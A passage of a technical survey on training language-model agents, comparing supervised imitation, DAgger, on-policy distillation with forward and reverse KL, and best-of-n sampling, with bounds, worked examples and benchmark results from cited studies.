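1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the student's chance of a mistake at step $t$ in the teacher's states. The average over the steps is $\epsilon$, so the sum is $T\epsilon$.
2. Until its first mistake, the student is in the same states as the teacher. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, which is at most $T\epsilon$.
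3. A student that has made no mistake pays the same cost as the teacher. After a mistake, the training data no longer limits what it does, and it can lose up to 1 at every step.
4. The expected extra cost at any single step is therefore at most $T\epsilon$, and over $T$ steps it is at most $T^2\epsilon$.

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that this mistake can spoil.

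The table gives the expected number of lost steps at an error rate of 1% per step in two extreme cases. With no recovery, the student loses the step where it makes its first mistake and every step after it, for an expected loss of $T - (1-\epsilon)\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^T\big)/\epsilon$. With immediate recovery, it loses only the steps where it makes a mistake.

| Steps in the task | Bound, $T^2\epsilon$ | No recovery | Immediate recovery |
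|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 901 | 10 |

Making the task ten times longer, from 10 to 100 steps, multiplies the loss by 70 without recovery and by 10 with it. Without recovery, the growth slows by 1,000 steps because a student can't lose more steps than the task has. Quadratic growth therefore describes only tasks short enough that the student often finishes without a mistake. For longer tasks, the quadratic bound still holds but is too loose to be useful.

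Real tasks usually fall between these extremes. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model learns to predict each output from the correct previous one, then has to rely on its own previous output. At an error rate of 1%, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 0.5 expected mistakes in 10 outputs and 29 in 100. The same formula describes a chain of yes-or-no outputs that each copy the one before, where a second mistake cancels the first. These accidental recoveries reduce the number of mistakes, but the total still grows far faster than the length of the task.

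### Labeling the states that the student reaches

In the same paper, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which changes where the training states come from but still has the teacher supply the actions.

1. Train the student on the teacher's own attempts.
2. Let the student act and record every state it reaches. The teacher may take over at some steps, less often in each round.
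3. Get the teacher's action for each recorded state, whichever of them acted there.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, retrain the student on everything, and go back to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the version of the student that does best on validation tasks.

A student that tends to open the wrong file thus gets examples of what to do after opening it.

The proof of the better bound imagines a relay in which the student takes the first $t$ steps and the teacher takes the rest. If the student takes no steps, the cost is the teacher's. Handing over one step later changes who acts at a single step, and after $T$ such changes the student does the whole task. Each change adds cost only if the student's action at that step differs from the teacher's. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The $T$ changes then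 add up to

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate in the states it reaches itself. This rate can be high even when the student makes few errors in the teacher's states, so a low SFT loss doesn't guarantee a small $\epsilon$.

The value of $u$ depends on the task. In bug fixing, opening the wrong file may waste a turn or two, while deleting code that can't be restored may ruin the rest of the attempt. If a teacher needs five steps to repair any mistake, a student with a 1% error rate loses at most 0.5 steps in a 10-step task and 5 in a 100-step task. If some mistakes are permanent, DAgger can't teach the student to recover from them, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

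Its guarantee also has conditions. Ross and colleagues show that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one version of the student has an error rate, in the states it reaches itself, close to that of the best single policy on all the collected data. That policy may still make many errors, since it has to handle more varied states than the teacher's attempts contain. The simplest version of the proof also assumes unlimited attempts in each round and a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks don't have.

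DAgger is harder to run than SFT because the teacher has to be available throughout training and able to judge states it would never have reached. Li and colleagues apply it to language-model agents, using a stronger model as the teacher. Outcome RL also trains on the student's own states and needs no teacher, but its reward gives less information about each step as tasks get longer.

### When copying should not get worse with length

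The quadratic bound holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether this is the right comparison, because longer tasks provide more examples of the teacher's behavior for the same number of demonstrations. If the same rule applies at every step, the student should learn it better and make fewer errors per step.

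They prove that the length of the task drops out of the bound entirely under four assumptions:

- some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly;
- training minimizes the log loss, the same loss as in SFT;
- the student uses one set of parameters for all steps;
- the total reward for a task has a fixed maximum $R$, however long the task is.

For a teacher that doesn't act at random, $n$ demonstrations then give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

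$$\text{expected reward lost} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the student could become. The horizon appears nowhere in the formula. If each step carries its own reward of up to 1, $R$ equals the horizon and the loss grows linearly, which is the rate that earlier theory had promised only for methods like DAgger.

The proof works with whole attempts instead of single steps. The log loss of a demonstration is the sum of the losses at its steps, so minimizing it fits the probability of the complete sequence of actions. This limits the chance that student and teacher disagree anywhere in the task, and a disagreement can lower the total reward by at most $R$. The student's and teacher's paths are identical until the first disagreement, so the chance of disagreement is the same along either path, and moving from the teacher's states to the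 student's adds no further error.

The 1% example fits this result if the error rate can change. A student with a 1% error rate has about a 10% chance of making a mistake in a 10-step task. If demonstrations of a 100-step task reduce its error rate to 0.1%, its chance of making a mistake during that task is still about 10%. If it can't recover from a mistake, it loses an average of about 5% of the steps in both cases.

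Foster and colleagues also show that, under these assumptions, no method that consults the teacher during training can beat SFT for every kind of student. DAgger can still do better in particular cases, such as a constructed two-step task where the teacher's first action is very hard to copy but any error is easy to correct at the second step. SFT has to learn that first action, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction.

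Language models meet three of the four assumptions fairly well. SFT uses the log loss, a transformer uses the same parameters at every token, and a bug fix that either passes or fails its tests has a maximum reward of 1. But language-model teachers sample their words at random, which weakens the guarantee. To halve the gap between its reward and the teacher's, the student then needs about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on the horizon if the maximum reward is fixed, but if every step has its own reward, it can grow with the square of the horizon, even for a method like DAgger.

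The most doubtful assumption is that the student can reproduce the teacher. Theorists call its failure misspecification. A model with 4 billion parameters may be unable to match the behavior of its 30-billion-parameter teacher, however many examples it sees. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best possible student differs from the teacher on a fixed share of steps, a simpler form of copying that only counts mismatched actions can again lose reward in proportion to the horizon. With the log loss, they prove a bound in which the horizon does not appear, but the bound measures the mismatch over whole attempts, and that mismatch can itself grow with their length.

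### Experiments on the cause

Foster and colleagues tested their theory by giving the student the same architecture as its teacher, but with randomly initialized parameters, so that an exact copy was possible. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in two tasks, a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the gap in reward between student and teacher did not grow with the horizon, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

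Error grew with sequence length when a small transformer imitating a teacher had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer sequences require a more complex rule. As indirect evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the teacher's weights also rose with length. The link between length and complexity matters for language models because a longer programming task usually involves more to understand as well as more steps. The effect was much milder for a simulated car that steered around obstacles.

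Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found the opposite pattern in similar walking tasks. Their teacher saw the simulator's true state, but the student usually saw only the last three observations, so it probably couldn't copy the teacher exactly. As they increased the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, scaling the total reward to the same range each time, the loss from SFT rose strongly and the loss from DAgger rose less. They suggest that misspecification, meaning the student's inability to represent the teacher, may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of demonstrations. They infer this largely from the contrast with Foster and colleagues' results, which came from a different setup. An experiment that varied only that ability would be more convincing.

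Their comparison with reinforcement learning shows another limit of copying. In simulations without random disturbances, DAgger reached the best scores on all three tasks and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. When they added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning scored higher, and its lead generally grew with the noise. Their theoretical model suggests this happens because noise makes it harder to infer the true state from past observations, so the student can't tell which of the teacher's actions to copy. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the teacher and can find actions that work well with the student's observations.

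*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests compounding errors more directly, using robot arms. Many robots plan a series of actions and carry out several of them before looking again. A common explanation for why this helps is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues reasoned that if this were the main cause, looking again after every action should work best once other methods have reduced compounding. They tested this on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a tabletop.

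With only 100 demonstrations, compounding seemed to matter. Even when the teacher's actions depended only on what the student could see, the student did best carrying out four actions before looking again. Increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the pattern only slightly. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 corrections from the point where an attempt went wrong, also had little effect. Most of the pattern came from teachers whose actions depended on the past, for example by pausing for a set time. A student that saw only two frames couldn't tell how long it had been pausing, and the corrections also depended on a past it couldn't see. When the student could see 16 or 20 frames, looking again after every one or two actions worked best.

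Here too, the student can't match its teacher, in this case because it lacks information. Li and colleagues' agents see the full history of commands and outputs, so this problem should be smaller for them. Zeng and colleagues tried extra demonstrations and the DAgger variant as remedies for compounding errors in only one of their tasks, and they did not measure how the loss grows with task length. Their results don't show that compounding is a minor problem for long tasks in general.

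DAgger can also fail completely. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, Chandok and Park (2026) trained a model to copy the clicks of simulated annotators on nine tasks. It scored 0% on two of them, which involved marking moving animals and their limbs over roughly 200 to 660 actions. They then tried DAgger, collecting 50 new attempts per task in which the model took 90% of the actions and a program with access to the right answer took the rest. After retraining on the program's labels, the model still scored 0% on both tasks. It placed no markers in 60 test attempts and hit the 500-step limit every time.

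They conclude that the tasks are fundamentally difficult and that compounding errors are not the cause. Their figures for the limb task support this. When the history came from the simulated annotator, so that mistakes could not compound, the model placed only 37% of its markers within five pixels of the target. Because the model makes so many errors even in the annotator's states, training it on its own states isn't the most urgent need. But they ran only one round of DAgger, with few attempts, so the result is weak evidence about what repeated rounds might achieve.

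On an easier task, tracking colored dots, the same study found that a model can learn to recover from mistakes through plain copying if its examples include recoveries. The simulated annotators made mistakes on about 9% of their placements and then clicked "undo". The trained model made mistakes on only about 1% and rarely used "undo", but when Chandok and Park put it in a state just after a mistake, it chose "undo" almost every time. Solutions from reasoning models also contain wrong turns followed by corrections, which may partly explain why student models learn more from them than from polished solutions.

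## Teacher feedback on the model's own attempts

DAgger reduces compounding errors by training the student in states that the student itself reaches. In those states, a language-model teacher can either write the turn it would have taken, as in DAgger, or rate each token the student wrote, which researchers call on-policy distillation. Rating takes less compute because the teacher doesn't have to generate any text.

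### How on-policy distillation works

*TurnOPD* (2026) traces the method to two earlier training recipes, MiniLLM and GKD. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a simple version that repeats four steps.

1. The student writes attempts at a batch of prompts, as in outcome RL.
2. The teacher reads each attempt and computes the probability it would have given to every token in it.
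3. Each token receives a weight: its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student.
4. The update raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to its weight.

If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the weight is ln(0.06/0.6), or −2.3, and the token becomes less likely. If the student gives it 30% and the teacher gives it 60%, the weight is +0.7. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same weight.

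In an example from the post, a 4-billion-parameter student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalize the tokens that begin a wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the text before it.

The weight of a token ignores everything that comes after it. Thinking Machines also tried crediting tokens for later ones and saw no improvement. Ignoring later tokens lets the student train on unfinished attempts.

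The method requires the teacher's probabilities, and Li and colleagues point out that these are unavailable for closed models such as GPT and Gemini. They also describe a cold-start problem, in which a weak student fails most of its early attempts at long tasks, so the teacher mostly gives feedback on unproductive text.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. It has a direction, because one of the two distributions supplies the averaging weights. Let $\pi_T(v)$ and $\pi_S(v)$ be the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$ after the same text. Then

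$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, and reverse KL averages over the student's. The average weight in step 3 is the negative of the reverse KL. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B.

| Teacher's probabilities of A and B | Student's probabilities of A and B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
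|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL is large when the student assigns low probability to a token that the teacher uses often, while reverse KL is large when the student often uses a token to which the teacher assigns low probability.

Forward and reverse KL also produce different updates. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives the gradient with respect to the student's score for token $v$. It is $\pi_S(v) - \pi_T(v)$ for forward KL and $\pi_S(v)\big[\log(\pi_S(v)/\pi_T(v)) - D_{\text{reverse}}\big]$ for reverse KL. In the first row of the table, the gradient for the neglected token B is −0.49 with forward KL and −0.045 with reverse KL, so forward KL pushes the student toward B about eleven times as hard. If the student's probability of B were 0.1%, the reverse-KL gradient would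 shrink to −0.007, while the forward-KL gradient would stay near −0.5. Reverse KL is therefore slow to restore a token that the student has almost stopped using. Thinking Machines still prefers reverse KL because it leads the student to settle on one behavior instead of spreading its probability over several poor ones.

SFT on a teacher's solutions amounts to minimizing forward KL on text the teacher generated, using only the token the teacher sampled at each position. On-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL on text the student generated. Switching from one method to the other therefore changes both the loss and the source of the text.

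### Accuracy and cost in mathematics

Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 prompts with solutions written by a reasoning model, and it reached 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. Extrapolating from the earlier part of the curve suggests that continuing the supervised fine-tuning to the same score would take about 2 million prompts, but Thinking Machines did not test this.

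On-policy distillation needed about a ninth of that hypothetical run's computation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth if they had to be generated. The RL figures come from the Qwen3 Technical Report, in which a similar student reached 67.6% with RL in 17,920 GPU-hours and 74.4% with on-policy distillation in 1,800. None of these figures includes the computation used to train the teacher.

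In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained the same base model with RL, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had taken 70, and Thinking Machines estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation. The company thinks RL uses most of its computation to find a good strategy and little to learn it. On-policy distillation recovered nearly all of RL's gain here, but only because the RL run had already found the strategy.

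In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) applied all the methods to the same student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that averaged 72.5% on the same six tests.

| Method | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 44.4% |
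| GRPO | 31.8% | 47.8% |
| SFT | 33.5% | 51.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 37.1% | 54.4% |
| On-policy distillation with limits on the feedback | 41.6% | 57.1% |

On the average score, the recovered share is about 210% for SFT and 290% for plain on-policy distillation. The share can exceed 100% because GRPO learned only from the student's own attempts, while the other two methods could draw on a much stronger model.

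The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. When Ko and colleagues used a teacher from another model family, which averaged 64.5%, plain on-policy distillation lowered the student's average from 44.4% to 35.1%. They attribute the drop to rare tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability, because the logarithm then produces huge negative weights. They estimate that 1% of the tokens accounted for about 96% of the total size of the early updates in mathematics. They limited the negative weights, left out the most extreme ones early in training, and later used only the tokens where the student was least certain. With the same teacher, these changes brought the student to 47.0%, slightly above its starting score.

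### DAgger for software repair

Li and colleagues apply DAgger to bug-fixing agents. At each turn, either the teacher or the student acts, chosen at random. Either way, the student trains to predict the turn the teacher would have taken. The turns the teacher does take keep the attempt from becoming hopeless.

They ran five rounds of 512 attempts each. The teacher took every turn in round one, about 80% of turns in round two and about 60% from then on, so the teacher still wrote most of the text at the end. They discarded attempts that ended without a valid patch and trained on each round's data alone, whereas the original algorithm keeps the data from all rounds.

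In a second version, modeled on the AggreVaTe algorithm, the student acts alone for a random number of turns, then the teacher finishes the attempt. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, of which Li and colleagues could run 466. The benchmark has known flaws, but all methods were tested on the same tasks.

| Method | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
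|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues trained the GRPO model on the smaller set of 293 tasks, so we can't tell from the GRPO row how far RL would have gone with the tasks used for the other methods.

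The SFT row isn't fully matched either. SFT used one teacher attempt per task and kept the 684 that passed the tests, while DAgger could use up to 2,560 attempts that only had to end in a valid patch. SFT's highest learning rate was also more than three times DAgger's. DAgger and on-policy distillation had the same learning rate and number of attempts, and the gap between them for the larger student was 3.6 points, or 17 tasks. Sampling error alone could produce a gap of that size, since the standard error of the difference is about 3 points if the two results are treated as independent.

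Much of the benefit of imitation came from learning to submit a patch. The smaller student submitted one on 52.1% of tasks before training and 97.6% after SFT. The share of submitted patches that solved the task was 21.5% before training, 23.5% after SFT, 23.8% after on-policy distillation and 27.9% after DAgger. The untrained model probably gave up more often on hard tasks, so these shares understate what SFT taught it. Even so, the share clearly rises only after DAgger.

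Li and colleagues also tested for covariate shift directly. They let the smaller student attempt 100 tasks and measured the reverse KL between it and the teacher on the text it produced. During SFT the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is what we would expect if a student that copies only the teacher's attempts drifts away from the teacher in states it reaches itself. These measurements don't establish how many of the additional solved tasks came from preventing that drift.

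### Handing a failing attempt to the teacher

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, let the student begin a repair and hand over to the teacher at a random turn between 0 and 30. In one attempt, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. Since the teacher completes the task, the project's tests can check the whole attempt, and the researchers kept only attempts that passed. They trained only on the teacher's turns, keeping the student's turns as context but masking them from the loss.

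The main student had 32 billion parameters and had already copied 2,000 attempts by the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Further training on 2,000 copied attempts raised its score to 34.4%, while training on 961 corrected attempts and 961 copied ones raised it to 39.0%, 4.6 points (23 tasks) more than copying alone. The advantage held with more data, as 961 corrected and 2,000 copied attempts gave 40.0%, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 copied attempts.

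These totals are close enough to rule out a simple effect of quantity. The two kinds of attempt also cover similar tasks, because Lauffer and colleagues drew the copied attempts from a pool that includes the problems they used for the corrections.

Two ablations, in which they removed one part of the recipe at a time, show how easily the gain can disappear.

| Recipe | 32-billion-parameter student | 7-billion-parameter student |
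|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 13.3% |
| Full recipe | 40.0% | 17% |
| Without masking the student's turns | 31.8% | 17% |
| Without filtering repetitive attempts | 36.4% | 11% |

The smaller student was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a different version of the benchmark, so the columns are not comparable. Training on the student's own turns removed nearly all of the larger student's gain, even though every attempt had ended in a correct patch. The repetition filter removed attempts that contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. In the larger setting it removed only 45 attempts, or 3.6% of the total, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. Some tasks are easy enough that an agent stuck in a loop still solves them, so passing the tests doesn't guarantee that an attempt is worth copying.

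Lauffer and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger student on attempts it had made entirely by itself, after filtering out failures and loops, and its score fell sharply. In the general training objective, taking contexts from the student helped, but taking the actions from it as well hurt.

They also measured covariate shift by converting the text of each attempt into an embedding (a list of numbers) at every turn. The distance between the students' and teacher's embeddings fell until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising slowly. The students moved away from the teacher over the course of a task even though they had already learned from its attempts. If corrections work by reducing this distance, corrections from later turns should help more. Three sets of 744 attempts, half of them corrections, gave 31.0% for handovers in turns 0–6, 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6%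 for turns 16–30. The order matches the prediction, but the highest and lowest results differ by eight tasks.

### Separating the source of the text from the loss

Piskorz and colleagues varied the source of the text by itself, which none of these experiments did. They used the full probability distributions of both the student and the teacher, so they could pair either direction of KL with text written by either model. They also varied the learning rate. Their main students had 1 billion parameters and their teachers had 8 billion. The tasks covered medical questions, science questions and the number game Countdown. They trained a separate teacher for each task so that the student had something to learn from it, and repeated each setting with three random seeds.

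The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The direction of the KL divergence mattered far more. Forward KL scored 71–73% with both learning rates and both text sources, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

Piskorz and colleagues then blended the two models' probabilities to produce text anywhere between the teacher's and the student's, and somewhat beyond both. On Countdown with three numbers, forward KL stayed above 80% across the range and varied by only 5.2 points at the lower learning rate. Reverse KL did much better when the text was closer to the student's. The difference comes from the gradients. Each forward-KL gradient with respect to a score lies between −1 and 1, so a small change in the blend can change the update only a little. The logarithm in reverse KL grows without bound as the teacher's probability for the student's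 token approaches zero. Ko and colleagues found the same problem.

In this experiment, the learning rate determined how much the model forgot of what it knew before. The average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, regardless of who wrote the training text. These results don't support the common argument that on-policy training reduces forgetting.

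When Piskorz and colleagues tested the same students on a harder version of Countdown with four numbers, those trained on text closer to their own generalized better, scoring about 10–15% higher with either direction of KL. This advantage didn't reliably last through further training with outcome RL. The highest final scores came from students trained on the teacher's text, although they had scored near 0% on that task before RL.

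These results come from short tasks, in which the teachers' answers averaged 94–135 tokens. Compounding errors should matter more in longer texts, so Piskorz and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics problems whose solutions averaged 622 tokens. At the lower learning rate, reverse KL on the student's own text gave the highest accuracy of all the settings. They call this only suggestive because they ran each setting once. No student in the study had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

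Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study forward and reverse KL mathematically, without training experiments or varying the learning rate. They ask what a student should converge to when it learns from several teachers. With forward KL, it should converge to a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities for each complete response. With reverse KL, it should converge to a weighted geometric mean, which raises each teacher's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them. The result can also apply to a single teacher if training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, because that model then acts as another teacher.

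In their example of a long task, each answer is a string of the letters a and b, and the correct first letter is a. An expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 starts with a 99% of the time. After a correct start, it picks a 99% of the time at each later position, and after a wrong start it picks every later letter at random. A second teacher, with a weight of 0.1, always picks at random. The student trained with forward KL starts correctly 94% of the time, whatever the length of the answer. For reverse KL, their formula gives 98% for an answer of one letter and 85% for 40 letters, and from 68 letters on the student starts with b more often than a. Reverse KL raises the teachers' probabilities to powers below one, which enlarges small probabilities. As answers get longer, a start with many equally likely continuations therefore becomes more likely relative to a start with one likely continuation.

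This failure is specific to the version of reverse KL that scores complete responses. Thinking Machines' method weights each token without considering what follows, so its target at the first letter doesn't depend on the length. Di and colleagues suggest that the effect may explain unstable training on long responses, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that imitation falls short because it trains on someone else's text. For short answers, the evidence is against the claim, because SFT already uses forward KL, and Piskorz and colleagues found that forward KL works about equally well on the teacher's text and the student's. For agents, the evidence is stronger. Two groups measured students drifting away from their teachers, and two kinds of correction raised scores by about 4 to 6 points over copying. But drift explains only part of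 the problem. For Li and colleagues' larger student, plain copying added 15.7 points and DAgger another 6.4, so the source of the text could account for at most 29% of the total gain.

More on-policy data does not always help. On-policy distillation, which uses only the student's attempts, did worse than DAgger, in which the teacher took 60% of the turns, and Lauffer and colleagues' student got worse when it trained on its own turns. The agent experiments fit the narrower claim that students benefit from seeing a competent teacher recover from situations the students get into. Testing this would take an agent experiment that varies which model writes the context while keeping the loss, learning rate, tasks and number of attempts fixed.

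The teacher's ability also limits what any of these methods can reach. *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026), which combines distillation with RL for multi-turn agents, describes on-policy distillation as improving quickly and then leveling off as the student approaches the teacher. RL improves much more slowly at first, but its reward doesn't depend on the teacher's ability.

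## Sampling many answers and picking one

Best-of-n sampling lets a model do better than its own average without a teacher, but the result depends as much on the verifier that picks the answer as on the model. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.7⁸, or 6%, so a perfect verifier finds a correct answer 94% of the time.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

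Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the software submits one accepted answer at random. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are correct and 27 of those pass, while 70 are wrong and 7 of those pass. An accepted answer is correct 27 times out of 34, or 79% of the time. Eight attempts give a correct submission 77% of the time, compared with 94% with a perfect verifier, and more attempts cannot raise that above 79%.

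If the software submits the answer that the verifier scores highest, extra attempts can do harm. Suppose one wrong answer in 1,000 scores higher than any correct one. The chance that the model in this example produces at least one such answer is 0.6% in 8 attempts, 24% in 400 and 89% in 3,200.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard version of this method for mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on written solutions to grade-school problems and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labeled each one correct or incorrect based on its final answer and trained a second model to predict the label. On test problems, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the second picked one. Together, the two models slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

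Accuracy rose with the number of attempts per problem up to about 400 and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Taking a majority vote among the top-scoring solutions helped, using the top 3 to 5 of 100 attempts or about the top 30 of 3,200. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the verifier may have relied on fairly crude cues. These models are long out of date, but extra attempts can lower accuracy with any verifier that gives high scores to some wrong solutions.

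### How far selection can move a model's answers

Imagine ranking all the answers a model could give from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of $n$ attempts lands at position $u$ with probability density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones is then

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

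because the average of $\ln u$ under this density is $-1/n$. The formula gives 1.2 for 8 attempts and 3.6 for 100. Each doubling of the attempts adds less than 0.7, so the model's answers shift slowly as $n$ grows.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to exact when every individual answer is very unlikely, but can be far too high when a few outcomes are common. If a model has two equally likely answers, one right and one wrong, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69. In the 30% example, a verifier that only separates right from wrong gives a divergence of 0.93 with eight attempts. With more attempts, the divergence approaches a maximum of $\ln(1/0.3)$, or about 1.2, at which every submitted answer is correct.

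The density also shows that selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most $n$. It can make a rare answer common but can't produce one the model would never write. Outcome RL has no such limit in principle, because it changes the model's parameters.

### Base and RL models over many attempts

If outcome RL mostly makes existing good answers more frequent, the base model should catch up given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing pass@k before and after RL. Both models got the same prompts, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

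Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics test sets. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, depending on the test and model. On the Minerva test set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, two especially strong RL models led their base models by nearly 30% on a single attempt but fell behind with more attempts. The same pattern held in programming for 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and in mathematics problems with pictures for a 7-billion-parameter model.

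Lucky guesses could favor the base model in mathematics, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model produced at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 grade-school problems that were solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

They also trained their own 7-billion-parameter model and measured it as training progressed. They held out 821 competition problems from the Omni-MATH set for testing.

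| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Single-attempt accuracy kept rising while pass@256 on Omni-MATH fell by 5.2 points, but after 150 steps the two versions were about equal at k = 256. Yue and colleagues also tried five other RL algorithms, and three of them matched or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH at that k. Their evidence that RL adds little at large k is therefore stronger than their evidence that it always lowers pass@k. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off with imitation, where more passes over the training solutions kept raising single-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems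 solved at least once in 100 attempts.

The RL models mostly solved problems that their base models could also solve. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. On a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter base model got 29 grade-school problems wrong when it always took its most probable token, and RL fixed them. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts. However, the same study found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

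A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, which helps explain why GRPO mostly reinforces solutions the model already finds. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher helped with a small number of problems at the edge of the model's ability so that some attempts could succeed. RL then improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL. Imitating a stronger teacher also adds solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

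### Sharpening the base model directly

If RL mainly makes a model's more probable answers even more frequent, a sampling procedure might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to sample complete answers $x$ from the power distribution

$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha$$

where $p$ is the base model and $\alpha = 4$. Raising probabilities to a power increases the advantage of probable answers over improbable ones.

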